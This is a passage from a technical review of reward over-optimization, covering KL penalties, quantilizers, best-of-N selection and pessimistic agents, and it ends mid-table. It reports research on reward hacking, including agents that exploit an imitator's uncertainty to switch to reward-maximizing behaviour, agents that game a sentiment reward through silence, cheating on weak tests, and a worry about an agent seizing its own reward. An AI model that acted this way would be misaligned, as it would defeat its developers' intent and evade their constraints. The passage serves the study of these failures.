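0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats

This much drift is not unusual. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence of 6 nats in one task and 10 in another.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take the same action at most once in 100,000 times, and its KL divergence from its base policy is 2.3 nats. The table compares this cap on the action's probability with the highest probabilities that KL limits of 2.3 and 10 nats allow.

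| How often the base policy takes the action | Cap for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Highest probability within 2.3 nats | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 1 in 100 | 43% | 100% |
| Once in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 76% |
| Once in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% | 52% |

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, and logarithms grow slowly. If the disaster becomes a thousand times rarer under the base policy, it also becomes a thousand times rarer under the quantilizer, but its worst-case probability under the KL limit of 2.3 nats falls only from 20% to 13%.

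These are worst cases, and training creates no incentive to use all the permitted KL divergence on a disastrous answer unless that answer scores well. But its score may not need to be exceptionally high. With β = 0.1, if all other answers score the same, a one-in-a-million answer needs to score only 1.4 points higher to become as likely as all the others combined.

A KL limit rules out anything the base policy would never do, but this helps little with a language model, which normally gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability.

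### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks when a KL penalty leads to good results despite errors in the reward. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as in the distribution of financial returns.

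"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof constructs a policy that copies the base policy almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high proxy reward.

For example, suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their total probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. It is smaller because these answers score a thousand times higher, so the policy can give them a thousand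 times less often, while the divergence per high-scoring answer less than doubles.

This trick fails with light tails. If the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), the same increase requires a KL divergence of about 15 nats, whether the policy targets scores above 100 or above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light tails, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero can gain almost nothing.

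Together, the two results produce the failure named in the paper's title, catastrophic Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy reward it is trained for and still be no better than the base policy on the true reward. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it is necessarily harmful.

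Kwa and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the penalty with a cutoff, keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold is equivalent to lowering q in a quantilizer. With heavy-tailed errors, the benefit of a higher threshold eventually disappears. A quantilizer with a fixed q still has its bound on harm, because that bound does not depend on the distribution of the errors.

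They also prove that weakening the penalty increases the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose that only mediocre answers can have large errors, while the reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero.

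To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. One test on the random strings was ambiguous, but such strings poorly represent the output of a base policy.

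Sampling gives little information about the most extreme scores, so they also searched for strings that the larger reward model scored as highly as possible. The highest-scoring string they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Simply picking good answers raises the reward far more per nat.

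The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Still, the evidence is against this particular failure in these reward models, so the theorem doesn't reach grade 3. It is valuable for identifying in advance a property that would make the penalty useless, but the tested systems did not seem to have that property. The researchers think real errors probably do depend on the true reward, which would explain why other experiments have found that too much optimization makes models worse. In that case, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training works as well as it does.

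### When the base policy is only an imitation

Designers trust certain people, but the base policy is a model trained to predict what such people write. The discussion so far has ignored this difference and assumed that designers trust the base policy itself. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference can make the KL penalty ineffective.

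Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to a trusted person and still be far from that person. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it with 1% probability. The imitation error, as usually measured, is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

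To examine whether a better imitator would solve this problem, Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal one, Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could be producing the person's behaviour a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of program length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule with each new observation of that behaviour.

For any program that has predicted the person well so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until some new event first happens, say snow in June, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, because it has never snowed in June. The second is longer only by the instructions needed to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a good policy. If these take Δ bits, the imitator must give the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The imitator therefore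 assigns some probability to the person maximizing reward once it snows in June, however good the person is.

An agent under a KL penalty can exploit this uncertainty. It waits for the event and then follows the reward-maximizing policy, to which the imitator had always assigned some probability. The total KL divergence over the rest of the agent's existence is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 100, this is 69 nats, which is less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens. Little divergence accumulates after the switch, because the imitator updates on the new behaviour and begins to predict it.

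Watching the person for longer doesn't change the bound, except that the agent may have to wait for a more complex event. Cohen and colleagues prove that this wait offers hardly any protection, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

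Choosing another measure of distance does not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues found that total variation distance, which compares probabilities by their differences instead of their ratios, is worse. Under a limit on total variation, the optimized policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward, even when the base policy is the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty and using a more pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure.

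No real system is a Solomonoff inductor, so they tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second, small model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's proxy reward. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. Instead of a KL penalty, the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, and its design prevented it from exceeding that budget.

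The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher stays silent, the student tends to do so too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Mixtral gives silence a low probability at first, so the agents used most of their KL budget on the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

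Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and chose the base model over the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, silent turns stayed about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20, although the KL divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average KL divergence per token could easily miss this effect.

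A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that its base model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory suggests.

The argument is that an imitator gives some probability to things the person would never do, that an agent can amplify that probability, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple, and that the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. The experiment supports each of these claims except the third, that nearly optimal policies are simple. Silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded in this test, but its simplicity does not come from earning the most reward.

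Much of the danger depends on that missing step. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that seizes control of its own reward, and for a real system such a plan might be far from simple. The theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. The experiment earns a partial grade 3 because it was a real test and confirmed the mechanism, but it did not confirm the catastrophe, and the theorem does not literally describe the system tested.

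### Training agents without the penalty

Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still used the KL penalty in 2026. Developers have increasingly dropped it when training models to reason or to work as agents. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large Chinese open-weight model, reports removing the penalty in the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The model's training objective for agents also omits it.

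Tmax, a recipe for training small models to work in a computer's command line, also sets the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert's talk based on the textbook, one of Tmax's developers explains that a small penalty made the collapse of training runs less severe but also lowered the reward.

Lambert says that Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot, also trains without a penalty or reference policy. But according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the earlier versions K1.5 and K2 compared the model with a reference policy and repeatedly reset that reference to the current model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). Ten rounds with β = 1 can end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.1, so the pull towards the original base policy weakens with every reset.

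Besides faster learning, Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model. Second, with agents, a different kind of drift has become the pressing problem. To save time, developers let one copy of the model work on tasks while they update another, and training becomes unstable if the two copies differ too much. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Tmax* that runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The instability was absent in tasks of fewer than five turns and grew in tasks of more than ten.

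Developers now deal with this by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies of the model. This limits how far the model moves in one update, but many small updates can still add up to a change of any size.

Some teams still need the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing it easily led to collapse, which a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented. GLM-5's developers also brought back something like it at the end of training, when they pulled the model towards its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills that later stages had eroded. Both teams did this to make training work, not to limit what the model might do.

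Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own answers. This makes dropping the penalty less drastic than it sounds, although the tendency does not guarantee a limit on how far the model drifts.

Agents trained on pass-or-fail tests do not need the KL penalty to protect them from the heavy-tail failure, which cannot occur when every answer scores either 0 or 1. But pass-or-fail rewards are also where the penalty comes closest to producing a quantilizer. With a very small β, the best policy is the base policy restricted to answers that pass. If the base policy passes 10% of the time, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, which is the same limit a quantilizer with q = 0.1 imposes.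 A way of cheating the test that is rare under the base policy therefore stays rare, provided that honest solutions are common. With β = 0, a policy that always cheats scores as well as one that always solves the problem, and which of them results depends only on the details of training.

This matters because the tests can be unreliable. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect the tasks they had generated for Tmax, it classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. They repaired the tasks, and training on the repaired set produced a better model, probably because the tasks offered fewer shortcuts. Fixing the tests is better than using a KL penalty when possible, but someone has to notice what is wrong with them.

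Engineers adopted the penalty mainly because it improved their models, and dropped it where it no longer did. Anyone writing a safety case for an AI agent therefore cannot assume that the agent stayed close to human-like behaviour during training. Even where developers still use the penalty, a KL divergence of a few nats allows behaviour that the base policy would almost never show.

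## Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N improves a model's output without changing the model, whereas a KL penalty acts during training. It draws N answers to a prompt independently from the base policy, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a finished model's answers, and say that developers of frontier models also rely on such methods during training.

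Best-of-N can return an answer only if one of the N draws produced it. Each draw from the base policy produces answer y with probability π₀(y), so best-of-N returns y with probability at most N × π₀(y). This is the quantilizer's cap with q = 1/N, so best-of-N also raises the average hidden cost by at most a factor of N. If one base answer in a thousand is harmful, best-of-16 gives a harmful answer at most 1.6% of the time. The bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds for any rule for picking among N draws, even one that always picks the worst.

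Best-of-N and a quantilizer treat answers below the top differently. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). With N = 16, the factor is 16 at the top, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and about 1/2,000 at the median. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 always picks from the top sixteenth, while best-of-16 does so 64% of the time. The average percentile of the chosen answer is 97 for the quantilizer and 94 for best-of-16. But imitating the quantilizer closely might require drawing 1,600 answers, a hundred times as many as best-of-16 uses, and picking at random from the top 100.

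The formula also gives the KL divergence. It is the average of ln(N × u^(N−1)) over the answers that best-of-N returns, and since ln u averages −1/N over those answers,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. It assumes that each answer is rare, but Beirami and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound in every case. For example, if a model can only flatter or criticize, flatters 10% of the time and gets a higher score for flattery, best-of-16 flatters 81% of the time, and the true divergence is 1.42 nats.

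In the worst case, best-of-N is much safer than its KL divergence suggests. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy. An optimizer limited to 10 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 76%, but best-of-60,000 can raise it to at most 6%. As with a quantilizer, though, this cap applies to a single choice and multiplies over repeated ones.

### How true reward rises and then falls

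A limit on harm does not guarantee any benefit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

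With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell, although the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward closely followed

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped at all.

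Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

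Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the proxy may then give higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Simple noise does not explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing from more answers raises the average true reward by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it.

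More human data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fits the highest true reward that optimization reaches to a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, about 10,000 comparisons are enough for half of the improvement over that range, and the other half takes the remaining 290,000.

### Finding the peak

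Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for a mathematical reason for the rise and fall in true reward. They describe each answer only by its proxy percentile, u. As N grows, the chosen answer tends to come from a higher percentile, and whether the true reward rises or falls depends on how good the answers there are.

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a score u, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and we choose the highest-scoring of N answers. The true reward equals u for the bottom 95% of answers, but the top 5% are worthless answers that fool the reward model. The average true reward of the chosen answer is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1). It rises from 0.45 for a single answer to a peak of 0.62 at N = 4, then falls to 0.39 at N = 16 and 0.04 at N = 64.

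Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-N and several similar rules, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates it, since steady improvement is one of the four cases.

They also state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy percentile is between 40 and 60 or between 99 and 99.9, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.21 for N = 1, 0.22 for N = 2, 0.09 for N = 8 and 0.70 for N = 256, then falls towards zero, so it has three turning points. The conclusion holds if the true reward has a single peak as a function of the proxy percentile. That is plausible for a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well and makes mistakes only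 among the highest-scoring ones, but it needs checking.

Slightly increasing N makes answers scoring above a certain percentile (the 94th, for N = 16) more likely and all others less likely. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the turning point, the N at which the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel out. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0, all N answers are equally likely to be picked, and with a very large λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. Because soft best-of-N still picks from N draws, it can make an answer at most N times as likely, the same cap as in ordinary best-of-N.

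In a first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. They defined a true reward that matched the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When this mismatch affected 5% of answers, soft selection with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. The researchers built the assumed form of the problem into this test, so the result shows that the algorithm works when the problem has that form.

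The second test was more realistic and resembled the one by Gao and colleagues. An established reward model supplied the true reward, and much smaller proxy models learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuning found the peak for all three selection rules tested when reward hacking occurred. The best setting was no selection at all if the proxy was misleading from the start.

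HedgeTune requires a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. A developer who has such a sample can also try several values of N, and Khalaf and colleagues say that this finds a good setting too. The theorem is useful in practice mostly because it guarantees that, if its conditions hold, the first peak is the only one.

### Penalizing uncertain scores

A single N chosen for all prompts will be too high for some and too low for others. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that stays safe however many answers it draws. They assume that the proxy's mean squared error over the base policy's answers is ε², and they measure how well the base policy covers good answers by a number C. If the goal is to match a policy that always answers correctly, and 10% of the base policy's answers are correct, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they prove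 that

regret of best-of-N ≤ C × ln(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

As N grows, the first term falls because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the proxy badly overrates. The second term follows from the cap, because a policy that makes no answer more than N times as likely can increase the mean squared error by at most a factor of N. With ε = 0.01, this term is 0.04 for N = 16 but 0.9 for N = 8,192, where the guarantee is almost useless.

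Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N does this badly in some cases. A proxy with error ε = 0.01 can be perfect except for one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-10,000 returns that answer 63% of the time. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have regret of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. If ε is 0.001, those regrets are about 0.01 and 0.001.

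Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies pessimism, which means acting on a low plausible estimate of value when the evidence is uncertain. It aims to multiply each answer's probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

where the cutoff c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It does this by drawing N answers, estimating c from their scores, and then going through the answers one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to this factor. The result is close to a quantilizer, although Huang and colleagues do not mention quantilizers. Answers below the cutoff disappear, and for the rest the factor grows in a straight line with the score. With β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 10 times as likely. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the limit is 22,000.

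The limit now depends on β instead of N. Drawing more answers only makes the approximation more accurate, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With the right β, the regret is as low as any method can guarantee in this setting, apart from constant factors. But the right β depends on ε and C, and developers seldom know either.

The experiments partly supported this. Huang and colleagues compared the two rules at N = 8,192 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions (MMLU), using four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the base model 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K, while the pessimistic rule made it 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest, best-of-N improved accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic rule did, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the comparison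 used the best β for the pessimistic rule and did not tune N for best-of-N.

This may be because, according to their theory, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. The advantage should be larger when quality comes in degrees, as with the correctness of a whole proof, but Huang and colleagues left that test for later.

Their rule treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) describes a method that separates them. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike those in its training data, so its error measures how strange an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's score and then applies best-of-N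 as usual. It is called "caution" because it reverses "curiosity", an older technique that gives agents a bonus for visiting places they cannot predict.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
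|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mostly non-mathematical reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two benchmarks that the small network had not seen, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so a method for using the reward model safely was of little use there.

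Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues see this as the method working as intended. It is less clear that a preference for typical answers would help when the best answer is unusual. The original worry about quantilizers, that a system that avoids strange answers also avoids brilliant ones, applies here too.

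Yu and colleagues criticize the earlier pessimistic rule as too conservative in practice. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Block helped develop both methods. They also prove that caution beats best-of-N when rewards are linear, but under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

### Robots that choose among actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same ideas on robot control, entirely in simulation. A model that turns images and instructions into movements proposed N short sequences of actions. A second simulation predicted the outcome of each, scored it for safety and progress, and selected the best. The researchers then introduced errors into the second simulation, either adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

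Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the share of attempts that finished the task without breaking a safety rule from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulation. But some tasks got much worse, such as handing over a soda, where completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and each result is based on ten attempts.

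At N = 75, soft selection did better than ordinary best-of-N:

| Error in the predictions | No selection | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

With the first two errors, soft selection was 8 to 9 points better than no selection, but only about 4 points better than best-of-75. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so its standard error is about 2 points. Choosing the best of several settings on the same tasks also slightly overstates soft selection's advantage. Khattar and colleagues call it "a modest mitigation", which seems fair.

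Soft selection cannot help much with actions that the second simulation wrongly predicts to be safe, because no rule that relies only on those predictions can filter them out. When the researchers replayed saved decisions with noisy object positions and allowed only actions that looked safe, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The cap on probability does not prevent these choices either, since a robot that makes up to 40 choices in a row can make some sequences 75⁴⁰ times as likely.

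### When the reward itself has to be learned

Huang and colleagues' theorems assume that the reward model is given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026), Hanneke, Wang and Xu asked when a learner can pick good answers after seeing only examples. In their model, every answer is either good or bad, and the base policy gives a good one with at least some fixed probability. The learner sees prompts with several answers each, labelled good or bad, and must then pick a good answer to a new prompt. As in PAC learning, it must succeed with high probability.

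This is provably possible exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which there is a list of d cases, each with a prompt and two answers, where every way of marking one answer good and the other bad in each case agrees with some reward function that the learner considers possible. Seeing which answers are good in some of these cases therefore reveals nothing about the rest.

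One method trains a learner to compare two answers instead of scoring each one. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose B candidates are bad, at least one is good, and the learner correctly judges every pair with one of each. Every good candidate then beats all B bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones, so the winner is good. If a tenth of the base policy's answers are good, 53 candidates are enough for a 99% chance of returning a good answer, given enough training data.

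Ordinary best-of-N with a learned reward can fail where this method succeeds. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, and the second is good for some prompts in no predictable pattern. A learner can succeed without data by returning the first answer whenever it is available. But a learner that fits a good-or-bad reward function to its examples may wrongly predict that the second answer is good for a new prompt, and choose it. Pessimism solves this case, but a pessimistic learner fails when each candidate is bad according to some reward function that still fits the data, because it rejects them all.

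These results rely on realizability, and the failure of learned rewards applies only to rewards of 0 or 1. Actual reward models give scores in between, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such scores avoid the problem. They report no experiments, so for now their theorem belongs in grade 5, the lowest, for results with no visible effect on practice, though that could change because the theorem is only a few months old.

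### Theory mostly followed practice

Yu and colleagues trace best-of-N for language models to OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. Taylor had defined the quantilizer five years earlier, but little evidence connects the two. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor once, in a list of ways to reduce over-optimization, and do not mention that best-of-N is nearly the same as a quantilizer. Drawing several answers and keeping the best is also an obvious idea that doesn't require a theorem. Grade 2, independent discovery, fits best.

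The analysis also came later. Gao and colleagues took the KL formula from an appendix to the 2020 summarization paper, and Beirami and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is an upper bound. Engineers already knew that true reward rises and then falls when Gao and colleagues measured it, and the theorems about it date from 2025. A toy model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020 had produced very similar curves, so it arguably anticipated the measurements, though not the discovery of the phenomenon.

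The 2025 theorems get a modest grade of 3. They explain why the decline happens and why a weak reward model makes it worse, and the experiments could have contradicted them. But one of the theorems is hard to refute because it allows four different shapes, and the advantage Huang and colleagues proved for their rule was often too small to detect.

Pessimistic selection is the exception, because the theory came first. The principle comes from the theory of reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. Huang and colleagues derived their rule from it, Yu and colleagues built a more practical version, and Khattar and colleagues applied the language-model papers' diagnosis, and their remedy of soft selection, to robotics. These papers are good evidence for grade 4 (vocabulary). Grade 1 (adoption) would require a developer to use one of these rules in a working product, which none of the three papers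 reports.

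## Bayesian agents that act only on agreement

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that allows for errors in its whole picture of the world, whereas pessimistic rules for choosing among a language model's answers allow for errors in a score. The agent keeps a large collection of world models, each a program that predicts observations and rewards (between 0 and 1) for any sequence of actions. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight.

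A number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. With β = 0.95, the agent lists its models from heaviest to lightest, stops once the list covers more than 95% of the total weight, and ignores the rest. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across the listed models and picks the plan for which this is highest.

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or a new shortcut, and has three world models:

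| World model | Weight | Reward on usual route | Reward on shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The shortcut is often blocked | 26% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The shortcut ends in a canal | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

The shortcut's average reward is 0.68, so an ordinary Bayesian agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models, finds that the shortcut could earn as little as 0.2, and keeps to its usual route. It takes the canal into account only if β is at least 0.96.

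An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or any policy the designers trust. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

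Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

These results assume realizability, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include both the true world and the true mentor. They also give no bound on how long learning takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, because one early mistake may be irreparable.

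### Avoiding what has never happened

According to the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, as long as a program can recognize that event within certain limits on time and memory. Designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof gives the true world model a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, the data cannot distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the twin is always on the agent's list. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor choose. (The argument against the KL penalty used the same kind of twin, a program that imitates a person until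 it first snows in June. There it gave an optimizer an excuse to misbehave. Here it gives the agent a reason not to.)

If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

With w = 0.001 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. If each bit of description halves a model's weight, covering a catastrophe that takes a hundred more bits to describe requires β to be within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the weight of the true model but does not raise c.

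The theorem also applies to harmless events, many of which are simpler to describe than catastrophes. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented explosion will also refuse to open a window until the mentor has opened one. If rewards continue after the mentor does so, that refutes the twin that predicted zero reward, so the mentor in effect decides which new things are allowed.

This requires less of the mentor than supervision would. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out by accident themselves. Their agent relies only on the mentor not causing the disaster. But they describe no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because finding the plan with the best worst-case outcome across a huge set of programs is intractable.

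### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the same caution to a learner that has no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a self-driving car were replaced after every crash. This learner's environment never restarts, and it learns while it acts.

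The imitator keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the mentor and ranks them by weight. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

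Imagine an assistant that imitates a manager who handles refund requests. It has three hypotheses about how the manager responds to a certain kind of request, and α = 0.05, so all three are plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 (weight 60%) | Hypothesis 2 (weight 30%) | Hypothesis 3 (weight 10%) | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
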